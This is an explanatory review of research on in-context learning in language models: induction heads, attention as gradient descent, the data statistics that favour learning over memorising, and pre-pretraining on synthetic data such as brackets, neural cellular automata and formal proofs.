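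Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve language models by disabling each type in turn. Disabling function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks with examples much more, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, which suggests that the simpler induction mechanism may help the function-vector mechanism to form.

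These results support the recognition account, but they come from tasks that make recognition more likely. To find opposites or name capitals, a model needs knowledge that it can only have got from pre-training. Induction heads would probably matter more in a story full of invented names.

### Gradient descent by attention

Neither mechanism resembles gradient descent, which is how machine-learning programs usually learn. But in papers from 2022 and 2023, Akyürek et al. and von Oswald et al. argued that attention can carry out gradient descent too. Karpathy had this work in mind when he told Patel that learning in a conversation might not differ much from pre-training.

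Linear regression shows how it could work. The prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict y for a new x as w·x, where w is a list of weights to be learned. Half the sum of the squared errors is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent, with step size η and starting weights w₀, gives

w₁ = w₀ + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ) xᵢ

The prediction for the new x is then

w₁·x = w₀·x + Σᵢ [η (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)] (xᵢ·x)

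The last sum has the form of attention. The new x is the query, each xᵢ is a key, and the value is the expression in square brackets, which is the starting weights' error on that example times the step size. Each value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. Ordinary attention rescales these matches so that they are positive and add up to one. Linear attention is the version without this rescaling.

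For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit the rule y = 2x. With w₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the attention sum for x = 3 is 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 3. The right answer is 6, so one step covers half the distance. If the layer also replaces each yᵢ with the error that remains, a second layer can take another step and reach 4.5. The network's weights never change, and the w that improves exists only in the numbers the network computes from the prompt.

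This construction proves that a network *could* do gradient descent, because a person can choose weights that make it do so. Dherin, Munn and colleagues give a version of the derivation in *Learning without training* (2025) and call it an existence proof. To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on many random regression problems, and its predictions almost matched those of one gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues found that shallow trained transformers made predictions similar to those of gradient descent, while deeper ones came closer to the exact least-squares solution. So even in toy models, gradient descent was not always the best description of what the trained network did.

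All these networks trained only on regression problems laid out as examples. Shen and colleagues (2024) object that language models train on ordinary text, and that the hand-built weights look nothing like those of real models. They also note that the order of examples doesn't affect gradient descent on a whole batch, but can change a language model's answers. Gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, so this argument alone doesn't rule out gradient descent. But they also tested LLaMA-7B with examples in its prompt and after gradient descent on the same examples, and found that the two methods changed its predictions in different ways.

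Breslow and colleagues also treat the two kinds of model as distinct. They cite a network trained to infer linear functions and cosines from examples, which failed on combinations of the two, whereas language models adapt to many kinds of problem that nobody set out to train them on.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) reports results that support the same conclusion. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, answered 87.7% of questions about short passages correctly when the passage was in its prompt. When it was instead trained on the passage for one gradient step and then given the question alone, it answered 47.3% correctly. Reading the passage therefore had a different effect from an ordinary training step on the same words. This counts against the simplest version of the gradient-descent account, though not against the possibility that a network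 internally minimises some other error.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model's starting weights so that it would learn more from a single gradient step. That raised the score to 58.6%, and a version that confined the changes to a small set of added weights reached 72.0%. Ordinary pre-training had therefore left the model much better prepared to learn from its context than from changes to its weights, though a second round of the outer loop could partly correct that.

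### Context as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues make a more general claim, which covers any context and any kind of attention. In a transformer, attention passes its output to an ordinary network that begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the output of attention without the context and a′ the output with it. The effect of the context on the next step is then the same as if the context were absent and W had changed by

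ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), which is the difference that the context made. For example, with single numbers, if W is 3 and the context changes the input from 2 to 4, the result is 12. Keeping the input at 2 and changing W to 6 gives the same result. The change to W is "low-rank" (specifically, rank one), which means that it alters the matrix's effect on a single direction and leaves its effect on all perpendicular directions unchanged.

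This is an identity, so it holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that almost any series of changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. Their evidence that the changes amount to useful learning comes from small transformers trained on linear regression. In these models, the implied changes reduced the error much as ordinary training on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions.

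The formula weakens Javed's objection that adapting in context is only a change of state. For any one token, a change of state and a suitable change of weights have exactly the same effect. The two still differ because the context's effect disappears when the context is removed, and because ΔW is different for every token. Dherin and colleagues approximated these changes with one fixed change in a single-layer network, but they haven't shown that this works in a language model.

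### How much of it is learning

How much of the benefit of examples comes from recognition and how much from learning depends on the model and the task. In the 2022 classification tests, which used models of up to 175 billion weights, nearly all of it came from recognition. Larger models in 2023 also learned new labels for familiar categories. When the task is to classify meaningless symbols or identify who wrote a private message, any improvement beyond the format of the answers has to come largely from learning, which generally takes dozens of examples.

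Karpathy was therefore right to tell Patel that pre-training produces a learning algorithm as well as knowledge. The DNA models suggest that this doesn't require human language. But the algorithm is easy to overrate, because most prompts involve tasks a model can already do.

The results are also compatible with most of what Byrnes believes. A person could explain most of the rules in these tests in a sentence or write them as a short program, and even telling two writers apart means finding one set of regularities. A model could pass all of these tests and still fail Byrnes's test with the linear algebra textbooks, where each new concept depends on the last.

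## What makes training produce a learner rather than a memoriser

Tests of in-context learning suggest that pre-training produces a learner of some kind. Byrnes doubted that it would produce a good one, because a model can always raise its score by storing more answers without getting better at learning. Something must therefore stop memorisation from displacing learning. To find out what, researchers have trained small networks on artificial data, where they control how many tasks there are and whether memorising them would be enough to do well.

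### How many tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks and kept almost everything else the same. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer received up to 16 inputs x, each also a list of eight numbers. Each input had a target y, equal to w·x plus random noise, which the transformer had to predict from the input and the input-target pairs before it. The researchers trained it only on a fixed set of M randomly chosen tasks, with new inputs and noise every time, then tested it on tasks outside the set.

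Two different predictors are ideal here, depending on which tasks count. For the training tasks, the lowest possible error comes from an average over the known list:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾

where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.25. A known task whose predictions are far from the targets gets almost no weight. This predictor works the same way as the two-coin model, with a longer list of tasks in place of the two coins.

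For tasks from the whole range, the best predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits w directly to the pairs and shrinks it slightly towards zero, which helps when there are few pairs. It contains no list of tasks.

For example, suppose w is a single number and the known tasks have w = −1 and w = 3. A new task has w = 2, and the prompt contains the noiseless pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The averaging predictor gives nearly all the weight to 3, so for x = 3 it predicts 9. Ridge regression estimates w as 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6. With more pairs, ridge regression would get closer to 6, but the averaging predictor would stay at 9.

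Raventós and colleagues ran both ideal predictors on the same sequences as the transformer, then measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each predictor. Comparing predictions is more informative than comparing scores, because two methods can make equally large errors for different reasons.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did nearly as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones, like the averaging predictor. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers located the switch by training on more sequences per task. The extra training made the transformer less like ridge regression with 16,384 tasks, but more like it with 32,768. In a smaller transformer, the switch came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and four times as much training didn't move it.

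Even above the threshold, the averaging predictor has the lower training loss. The transformer could solve new tasks only because training had not taken it to the predictor that minimises that loss. Raventós and colleagues also built a memoriser with a blurred memory, by replacing each known task with a cloud of similar tasks, and gave it the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so it wasn't just a blurred memoriser.

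The threshold also rose fairly slowly as the tasks got harder. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of w, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover the whole range grows exponentially. This is encouraging because language models can't have trained on every task people give them. But, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text.

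### Learning to classify something else

Linear regression problems are rather alike, so a network that solves new ones might still be a narrow learner. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had set a more demanding test in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they picked a random matrix, multiplied every image by it, and shuffled which label went with which digit. A transformer received images and labels from one task and had to predict each label in turn.

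When trained on few tasks, the transformer did as well on the first image of a sequence as on the last, so it had memorised the tasks. With more tasks, it improved over a sequence, but only if the task came from its training set, which is task recognition. It also improved on new tasks only when trained on at least 8,192. With that many, it could learn to classify pictures that weren't digits. The table compares its accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 examples, with that of an ordinary network that gradient descent updated after each example.

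| Test images | Transformer trained on scrambled digits | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, newly scrambled | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing | 62% | 51% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% |
| Colour photos | 19% | 15% |
| House numbers | 15% | 10% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. The transformer had no knowledge of clothing but still learned faster from 99 examples than gradient descent did, so training seems to have produced a learning algorithm. The last two rows show how limited that algorithm was.

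Kirsch and colleagues also found that memorising can help. Training often stalled for tens of thousands of steps before any learning algorithm appeared. When part of each batch used one fixed assignment of labels, which was easy to memorise, the network memorised first and then went on to learn without the stall. They suspect that language contains many such easy sub-tasks. If so, stored knowledge can help a learning algorithm develop as well as compete with it, a possibility that Byrnes's argument leaves out.

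### Bursts, rare words and skewed frequencies

Ordinary text does not come as thousands of scrambled tasks, and most words keep their meanings from one document to the next. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the statistics of the data. They used 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labelled drawings, then a ninth for the network to label. Each character normally kept one label throughout training, so a network could memorise every label. But in some sequences, called bursty, three of the eight labelled drawings showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could also find the answer in the context.

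Afterwards, the researchers tested for in-context learning with two new characters, which they labelled 0 and 1 at random. To test for memorised labels, they used familiar characters that didn't appear earlier in the sequence.

Networks learned better from context when more of the training sequences were bursty and when there were more characters, each of them rarer. Both conditions were necessary. Giving a character several possible labels also helped, as long as it kept the same one within a sequence. More surprisingly, more varied handwriting helped too. It makes a character harder to recognise, but it hampered memorising more than it hampered looking for a match in the context.

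Text has all these features. For example, a minor character's surname may appear forty times in one chapter of a novel and almost nowhere else.

In these experiments, most changes that strengthened in-context learning weakened memorising, and no network was good at both. Language models do both, and Chan and colleagues found that a likely reason is how often each item appears. Every character had been equally common until then, but they now made the frequency of the character with rank r proportional to 1/r^α (a Zipfian distribution). With 12,800 characters (the originals plus rotated and mirrored copies) and α = 1, the ten most common make up about 29% of appearances, while the thousandth accounts for about one in 10,000. At that setting, the network memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. It memorised nothing when all characters were equally common, and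 it lost the ability to learn from context when the distribution was too skewed.

Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this pattern, with α close to 1. The match with the best value may be luck, since Chan and colleagues expect that value to depend on how the network is trained. The explanation doesn't depend on the match, because a skewed distribution gives a network some items worth storing and a long tail of items that aren't.

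The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, an older design that compresses everything read so far into a fixed-size memory, never got above chance on new characters. Kirsch and colleagues compared several designs and found that the size of this working memory was a better predictor of how well a network learned than its number of weights. Transformers have a particularly large working memory because they can look back at every earlier position. Small recurrent networks can learn from context if there is little to remember, as when they count coin flips.

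### The learner can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps on data in which every sequence was bursty. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then slowly faded, while recall of memorised labels improved. The training loss kept falling as this happened, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

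Reading the label from the context would have solved every training sequence, so it isn't obvious why the network switched to stored labels. The researchers suggest that it switched because attention has to match the new drawing to earlier drawings of the same character, and the match is never perfect, whereas using a stored label doesn't require a match. More characters and a moderate skew in their frequencies delayed the fading. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as they trained, although the network then memorised hardly anything.

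In a later paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), an overlapping team of Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer to find out what replaced in-context learning. They found a hybrid strategy in which the network had memorised each character's label but gave it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. When they swapped the two labels in a prompt, the network followed the swap early in training and ignored it later.

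The two strategies share second-layer heads that find a label in the context and copy it to the output. During in-context learning, first-layer heads supply information about which drawing came before each label, as in an induction head. Later, the first-layer heads stop attending to the previous token, while the second layer barely changes. This helps to explain why in-context learning appears at all, even though it later fades. The second layer forms as the hybrid slowly develops, and in-context learning can use it before the hybrid is complete.

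In-context learning persisted when the drawing to be labelled was identical to one in the context. This fits the idea that imperfect matching causes in-context learning to fade.

### What memorising costs

A more general explanation comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treat a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of a memoriser's, which come from the list of training tasks, and a learner's, which come from the whole range that the tasks belong to. The weights depend on how well each one predicts the training data and how complicated it is. The log odds in favour of the memoriser are

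γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is than the learner's. ΔK is the extra penalty on the memoriser for being more complicated. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from training builds up (this α is unrelated to the skew in word frequencies). To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs. A memoriser needs a record of every task, so its file grows with the number of tasks, while the learner's stays short.

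At the start of training, N is small and the penalty decides, so the network behaves like a learner. As N grows, the memoriser's lower loss counts for more and eventually wins. Additional tasks make the memoriser more complicated and also reduce its advantage in loss, so the switch comes later. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make the learner last four times as long. After fitting only three parameters, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the transformers' outputs very closely in three kinds of task, throughout training and for numbers of tasks they hadn't used in the fitting.

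Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about whether the learner lasts. Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw transformers move only towards ridge regression, and concluded that the learner would persist. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, at least in a simple task of drawing coloured balls from urns. In their view, the threshold is the point beyond which the learner takes longer to fade than anyone trains a model for. In practice, a developer with a finite budget would get a learner either way.

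A network seems to need plenty of room to run a learning procedure but not too much room to store answers. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks memorised more when the layers thought to store most facts were widened, and Raventós and colleagues found that making their small transformer larger raised its threshold. These results support Byrnes's suggestion that evolution produced learners because genomes are too small to store the answers. But in the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, networks below a certain size never became general learners, and Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that widening the channel shared by all the layers slowed the fading. A small genome that builds a large brain roughly meets both conditions, if synapses count as room for learning.

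### More tasks of the wrong kind

Letey and colleagues show that adding training tasks, which helped in every case so far, can also do harm. They study a simplified linear transformer that learns regression from context and whose error has an exact formula. Part of that error depends on how the directions in which the training tasks vary line up with those in which the test tasks vary.

Suppose each task is to predict house prices in one town from floor area and distance to a station. In training, towns differ a lot in how much floor area matters (a variance of 1.9) and very little in how much distance matters (0.1). As an intuition for their formula, Letey and colleagues offer a crude measure of mismatch, which is the test variance divided by the training variance, averaged over the directions (here, the effects of floor area and distance). It is 1 if the test towns vary just as the training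 towns did. If the test towns have the same total variance but differ only in how much floor area matters, it is about 0.5, and if they differ only in how much distance matters, it is 10.

More training tasks reduce the error when the match between training and test tasks is good, but can increase it when the match is poor, presumably because the model gets better at treating distance as nearly irrelevant. Letey and colleagues report that their measure of this match also predicts the errors of ordinary transformers on regression. They also found cases in which the best training tasks were distributed differently from the test tasks. A count of tasks, such as 8,192 or 32,768, is therefore only meaningful for a particular range of tasks.

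### A model trained on DNA

In all these experiments, researchers designed the data to contain tasks. Nobody designed DNA that way, so DNA models are a good way to test whether learning from examples requires training on human text. Breslow and colleagues found that the DNA model Evo2 learned rules for changing binary strings from examples, as the language model Qwen3 did.

With 128 examples in the prompt, the versions of Evo2 with 7 and 40 billion weights got over 40% of the answers exactly right, and the largest Qwen3, with 14 billion, got close to 35%. Always guessing the most common output did worse, and didn't improve with more examples. The largest Evo2 and Qwen3 models took similar amounts of computing to train. Qwen3 kept improving with size, while Evo2 improved a lot between 1 and 7 billion weights and hardly at all after that.

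Evo2 particularly outperformed Qwen3 on rules in which several input digits affected the output. On rules that depended on four digits, Evo2 stayed above 40% while Qwen3 fell below 20%. Evo2 also copied a whole string five times out of eight, while Qwen3 did so once.

Breslow and colleagues say their result proves only that in-context learning exists in a DNA model. It does not show that DNA makes better learners than text does. Qwen3 copies strings easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks between them, but the researchers had removed these to keep the prompts unfamiliar. Evo2 had also spent its whole training on long runs of four symbols.

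That is still enough to show that human language isn't necessary, but not that any large body of data would do. Repeated stretches of DNA that lie close together are much like the bursts Chan and colleagues describe. Breslow and colleagues favour the view that learning comes from compressing any data rich in patterns, but they allow that certain statistics shared by text and DNA may also be needed. The experiments with handwritten characters suggest that these statistics are needed, since the same transformers failed to learn from context when the data lacked bursts or had too few characters.

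### Stable and changing environments

Biologists have a similar explanation for why animals learn. Evolution favours fixed traits in stable environments and learning in some changing ones. Stephens argued in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991) that learning is advantageous when the environment differs between generations but stays regular within a lifetime. If it changes too quickly, learning doesn't help because an animal's past experience no longer predicts what comes next.

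Dunlap and Stephens tested this idea on fruit flies in *Components of Change in the Evolution of Learning and Unlearned Preference* (2009). Over 30 generations, they varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how predictable the best choice was from one generation to the next. Some patterns of change favoured learning, and others selected against it.

The results with handwritten characters fit this explanation fairly well. The network stored the labels of common characters when those labels were fixed, as in a stable environment. It learned from context when a rare character appeared several times in one sequence, which is like a world that is new to each generation but regular within a lifetime. When the context had nothing to do with the final drawing, learning from it was useless, and networks trained mostly on such sequences learned from context less.

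The fading of in-context learning also has a counterpart in evolution. The labels in those experiments never changed, and the network eventually stored what it had been reading from the context, much as Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms came to inherit settings that their ancestors had to learn. But the organisms had fewer offspring the more trials they spent learning, whereas a transformer uses the same computation on a token whether it recalls the answer or works it out. If Singh and colleagues are right, the transformer switches to recall because recall is slightly more accurate. So we can't infer from biology how long a language model's ability to learn will last, or how varied its training text has to be.

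## Does pre-training help when the data contain no facts?

Networks trained on DNA or scrambled digits can learn from context, but this doesn't show that their training would help them with language. To test this, researchers first train a network on sequences that contain no facts about the world, then on text. If it learns the text faster than a network trained only on text, it must have gained something other than facts from the first phase.

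Researchers call the extra phase pre-pretraining because it comes before ordinary pre-training, and it is much shorter. If it improves later training, the network might have acquired a procedure for learning from context, or expectations about structure, such as that an opening symbol will be followed by a closing one. Its weights might also just have ended up at a size that makes further training easier, which would interest engineers but have little to do with inheriting an ability to learn. If there is no improvement, the network might still have acquired a procedure for learning from context, because text could teach the same procedure so quickly that having it in advance makes no difference.

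### Brackets before words

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained networks on music, computer code and strings of parentheses, and found that this helped the networks with real text afterwards. Wu, Li and Liang (2022) used simple algorithmic tasks. Much of the recent work follows Hu and colleagues (2025), who used bracket languages. In a Dyck language, every open bracket must close, and the most recently opened one closes first, as in ( [ { } ] ). In a shuffled Dyck language, brackets of different types may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. To predict which brackets can close next, a network has to keep track of all the brackets still open.

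Hu and colleagues reported that a model with a billion weights could reach the same performance with 33% less text if it trained on brackets first. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* that this figure comes from a single run. They repeated the experiment in six European languages, using three random seeds for each set-up. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights.

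For each of six languages, the smallest models had eight set-ups, which combined four bracket languages with two ways of splitting text into tokens. In English, seven of the eight set-ups gained in all three runs. In the other five languages, only 13 of the 40 set-ups gained in every run, six lost in every run, and 21 gained in some runs and lost in others.

If models learn something about grammar from brackets, shuffled brackets should help most with languages in which grammatical links between words often cross. Riazhskykh and colleagues found no stable relationship between the benefit and crossing links, and almost none between the benefit and the more than 20 other language properties they measured.

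### A new rule for every sequence

A bracket language has the same rules in every sequence, so a network can store them. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted data with rules that a network would have to work out anew for each sequence, so they used neural cellular automata in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all change at once according to one local rule. In a neural cellular automaton, that rule is a small neural network.

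To make one training sequence, a program does the following:

1. It gives a small network random weights, which stay fixed for the whole sequence. This network is the rule.
2. It fills a 12-by-12 grid at random, using ten colours.
3. For each cell, it feeds the network the colours of the three-by-three block around that cell. The network's output determines the cell's next colour, with very little randomness. All the cells change together, and the program repeats this to get a series of grids.
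4. It cuts each grid into two-by-two blocks. A block can have 10⁴ different colourings, so each block becomes one of 10,000 tokens. With markers for its start and end, a grid takes up 38 tokens.
5. It compresses the sequence with gzip, a standard file-compression program. If the result is less than half the original size, the sequence is too predictable and the program discards it.

A transformer then trains to predict the next token. It can't do better than chance on the first grid. Each later grid follows almost entirely from the one before, but a model can use this only if it has worked out the rule, which is new in every sequence. A sequence of 1,024 tokens contains about 27 grids, so a model can infer the rule from the early ones and then predict the rest. The transformer is in the same position as the any-coin model, except that it has to infer an update rule instead of a bias. The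 training set of 164 million tokens is enough for about 160,000 such sequences.

Coloured blocks and English words share no tokens, so before training on text, the researchers replaced the output layer and the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. They kept all the layers in between.

The table gives the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion weights, averaged over four runs. Perplexity is another way of stating the loss. A perplexity of 14 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens.

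| Pre-training text | No extra phase | Automaton first | Brackets first | Other web text first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Maths pages | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
| Computer code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

On web pages, the automaton phase lowered perplexity by 5.7%, or 0.085 bits per token out of 3.87. The gain was 8.6% for a model with 400 million weights and 5.8% for one with 3 billion. On a collection of educational web pages, the gain rose from 4% at 1.6 billion weights to 6% at 3 billion, and the larger model reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast.

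The effect on reasoning was smaller and less consistent. Lee and colleagues gave models up to 32 attempts at each school maths problem, and the share solved at least once rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the share solved rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one. Models of this size solve under 5% of the maths problems at the first attempt, so these tests are a weak measure of reasoning.

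The most surprising results are in the last column of the table. The same amount of extra web text did not improve the web-page model, and a model given ten times as much text, 1.6 billion tokens, still did about 5% worse than the one that started on coloured grids. The paper suggests that a network learns shallow, local patterns when it first trains on text, whereas with the grids it has to infer a rule from the start.

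### What the automaton leaves in the network

Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network to random weights between the automaton phase and the text phase to find out which parts the benefit came from. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most. The weights in the other layers, which many researchers associate with stored facts, were less useful. Keeping them made the model worse when it went on to train on web pages and made almost no difference when it trained on code.

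Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. After the automaton phase, networks had 22 times as many heads that attended to the right earlier place as networks with random weights. This is good evidence that data without facts can install part of a learning procedure. But random weights are a weak baseline, and training on text also produces induction heads, so the head start might be short.

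The best kind of grid also depended on the text the model was trained on next. Models trained on web pages did best after more complex grids, which gzip could not shrink below half their size. Models trained on code did best after simpler grids, which gzip shrank to 30–40% of their size. Code shrinks to about 32% and web text to 60–70%. This pattern makes more sense if the network picks up expectations about how complicated its data will be, as each of the coin models did from its training coins, and not only a general-purpose learning procedure.

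### A fifty-fold difference in the starting numbers

Lee and colleagues tested whether the automaton phase helps only by giving the network weights of a better size. They started one model from random weights with the same simple statistics as those of an automaton-trained model. Its perplexity was 17.77, compared with 17.83 for an ordinary start and 16.32 after the full automaton phase. A published recipe for making fresh attention layers resemble trained ones gave 17.81. These results seemed to rule out weight size as the explanation, but neither test varied the size of the numbers in the embedding table.

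Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the initial token embeddings in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*. In the original experiments, each token's embedding started as a list of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. With this setting, they reproduced the 400-million-weight experiment and found a 5.4% gain from the automaton phase. When they reduced the standard deviation to 0.02, a common choice for models of this type, the model without an automaton phase improved by 9.0%, and the automaton phase no longer made a detectable difference.

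Suppose the ordinary model's perplexity is 100 under the original setting. The automaton phase lowers it to 94.6, while smaller embeddings lower it to about 91 with or without automaton data. Perhaps the layers already trained with large embeddings had adapted to them, whereas new layers had to adapt while also learning English. If so, most of the apparent inheritance in this model was compensation for embeddings that were too large at the start.

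This undermines the original comparison more than the idea behind it. Stern and colleagues had to guess some details of the model, and they didn't search for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting. They also describe 1.6 billion weights as the largest size in the original work, so they don't address the results at 3 billion.

In their other experiments, the researchers used a version of Karpathy's nanochat program and tuned each method separately. In one, they trained a model with 336 million weights on a fixed amount of text, with or without an extra phase of training on the automaton or shuffled brackets. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both kinds of extra training gave better results than the best ordinary model, even though the researchers had chosen that model's starting weights with care. With 1 billion tokens, the extra training no longer gave an advantage.

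A useful prior would behave this way. When the two-coin model's assumptions are right, its lead over the any-coin model grows more slowly as the any-coin model learns the coin's bias. Similarly, the grids and brackets seem to give a network something real that it would soon have learned from text anyway. The small budgets are more interesting for a comparison with people, who may learn from around 100 million tokens of language.

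### Text instead of grids

In the fixed-text experiments, the pre-pretrained model gets extra computing. Using that computing to train on more text might work better, so Stern and colleagues also compared methods with the same total computing budget, of which 1%, 5% or sometimes 10% went to pre-pretraining.

Text did at least as well as synthetic data in every test. When the researchers limited text to 100 million tokens, the ordinary model had to train on the same text repeatedly, but it still reached a lower loss than with any of the synthetic data. When text was plentiful, they searched for the best model size at three computing budgets and found no sign that any kind of synthetic data would match text at larger budgets. They also trained a model with 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens, and replacing half a billion of those tokens with grids or brackets brought no improvement.

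By that stage the differences were very small, which makes them hard to interpret. Losing 1% of the text has almost no effect on a large run, so nearly equal results don't show whether the grids passed on anything. The experiment is more useful for answering the developer's question than the one about inheritance.

Training programs keep a running record of recent weight adjustments and use it to choose the size of the next ones. Previous studies, including that of Lee and colleagues, erased this record between the extra phase and the main one. Stern and colleagues found that erasing it made the text-then-text model worse, so they ran that model's two phases as one. Their finding helps to explain why extra web text had done so little in the earlier work. The model that started on coloured grids may therefore have beaten a text-then-text model that the erasure had weakened.

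As soon as text training began, models got worse at predicting the data they had first trained on, whether grids, brackets or code. When that data instead made up 5% of every batch throughout training, the models kept improving at predicting it, but there was no significant benefit for text overall. The researchers suspect that the abrupt switch to text overwrites whatever priors the network had acquired.

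Once a model reads only text, it no longer has any reason to expect coloured grids, so it could stop expecting them but keep its general ability to find rules. The paper raises this objection itself and replies that models also lost some skill at code, even though most of the tokens in code still appear in ordinary text. That is a reasonable answer, but much of the skill of predicting code is specific to code. Counting the induction heads before and after the switch would be more informative.

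Some evidence suggests that the extra phase has lasting effects. After training on text, Lee and colleagues' models that had started on grids attended mainly to nearby tokens in early layers and to distant ones in later layers, while ordinary models did the opposite. This difference does not necessarily make the models better.

### Larger models and a different explanation

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found that the gains from synthetic data persist in long training runs, at least on benchmarks. This suggests that ordinary text doesn't soon teach everything that synthetic data can. The models had between 500 million and 7 billion weights and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The main comparison combined three model sizes with four text mixtures. In nine of the twelve combinations, a short phase of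 training on shuffled brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points, and the mean gain among those nine was 1.6. An equally long phase of ordinary text barely changed the scores.

The gain was no smaller in larger models. It averaged 0.8 points at 500 million weights, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. The brackets also helped the only 7-billion-weight model tested. With brackets, the 3-billion-weight model needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens of text.

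These results are hard to reconcile with the failures at smaller sizes, but they don't flatly contradict them. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most combinations only once, and brackets can help or hurt depending on the seed. Stern and colleagues add that the larger study didn't vary the starting weights or claim a lower loss on text. Stern and colleagues mainly measured loss, so brackets may improve something that raises benchmark scores but hardly affects the average token.

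Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that synthetic data may help by improving long-range retrieval. They measured this ability by putting a list of nouns in the context and testing how well the model could predict the same list later on. Only the kinds of synthetic data that improved this ability improved the benchmark scores. Hu and colleagues had attributed the benefit of brackets to a preference for the nested structure of grammar, but in Yamaguchi and colleagues' larger study, models that were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones did not consistently do better on the benchmarks.

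Retrieving information from earlier in the context is a basic part of learning from it, and attention layers do the retrieving. This explanation therefore fits the earlier finding that most of the benefit comes from those layers. It also implies that the benefit may be narrow, because a model that is better at finding a list it has already read is not necessarily better at learning linear algebra from a textbook.

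In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) replaced the brackets with formal proofs. They collected 247 rules of inference, such as the one that derives Q from "P" and "if P then Q", and used them to generate proofs automatically. A model with 254 million weights learned to write the next step of a proof, then trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Its final perplexity was 11.07, compared with 11.18 for a model that had not trained on proofs first, a reduction of about 1%. Training on brackets first gave the same reduction.

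Starting with proofs worked better on tests of particular skills, such as changing the form of a word or answering questions about a passage. On 17 such tests, the model that began with proofs averaged 87.4%, the one that began with brackets 80.3% and the ordinary model 77.3%. But Cheng and colleagues kept only the tests on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%. This favours pre-pretraining, because they would have dropped a test on which only the ordinary model reached 80%. The seven-point difference between proofs and brackets is more interesting, because the selection doesn't obviously favour proofs over brackets.

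Even if this result holds up, it may be only weak evidence that a network can inherit an ability to learn. The rules of inference are the same in every proof, so a network can store them, and they are useful in text. The network would then start with knowledge of logic, even though that knowledge includes no facts about the world. The automaton is a cleaner test of a learning procedure because storing any one of its rules is useless.

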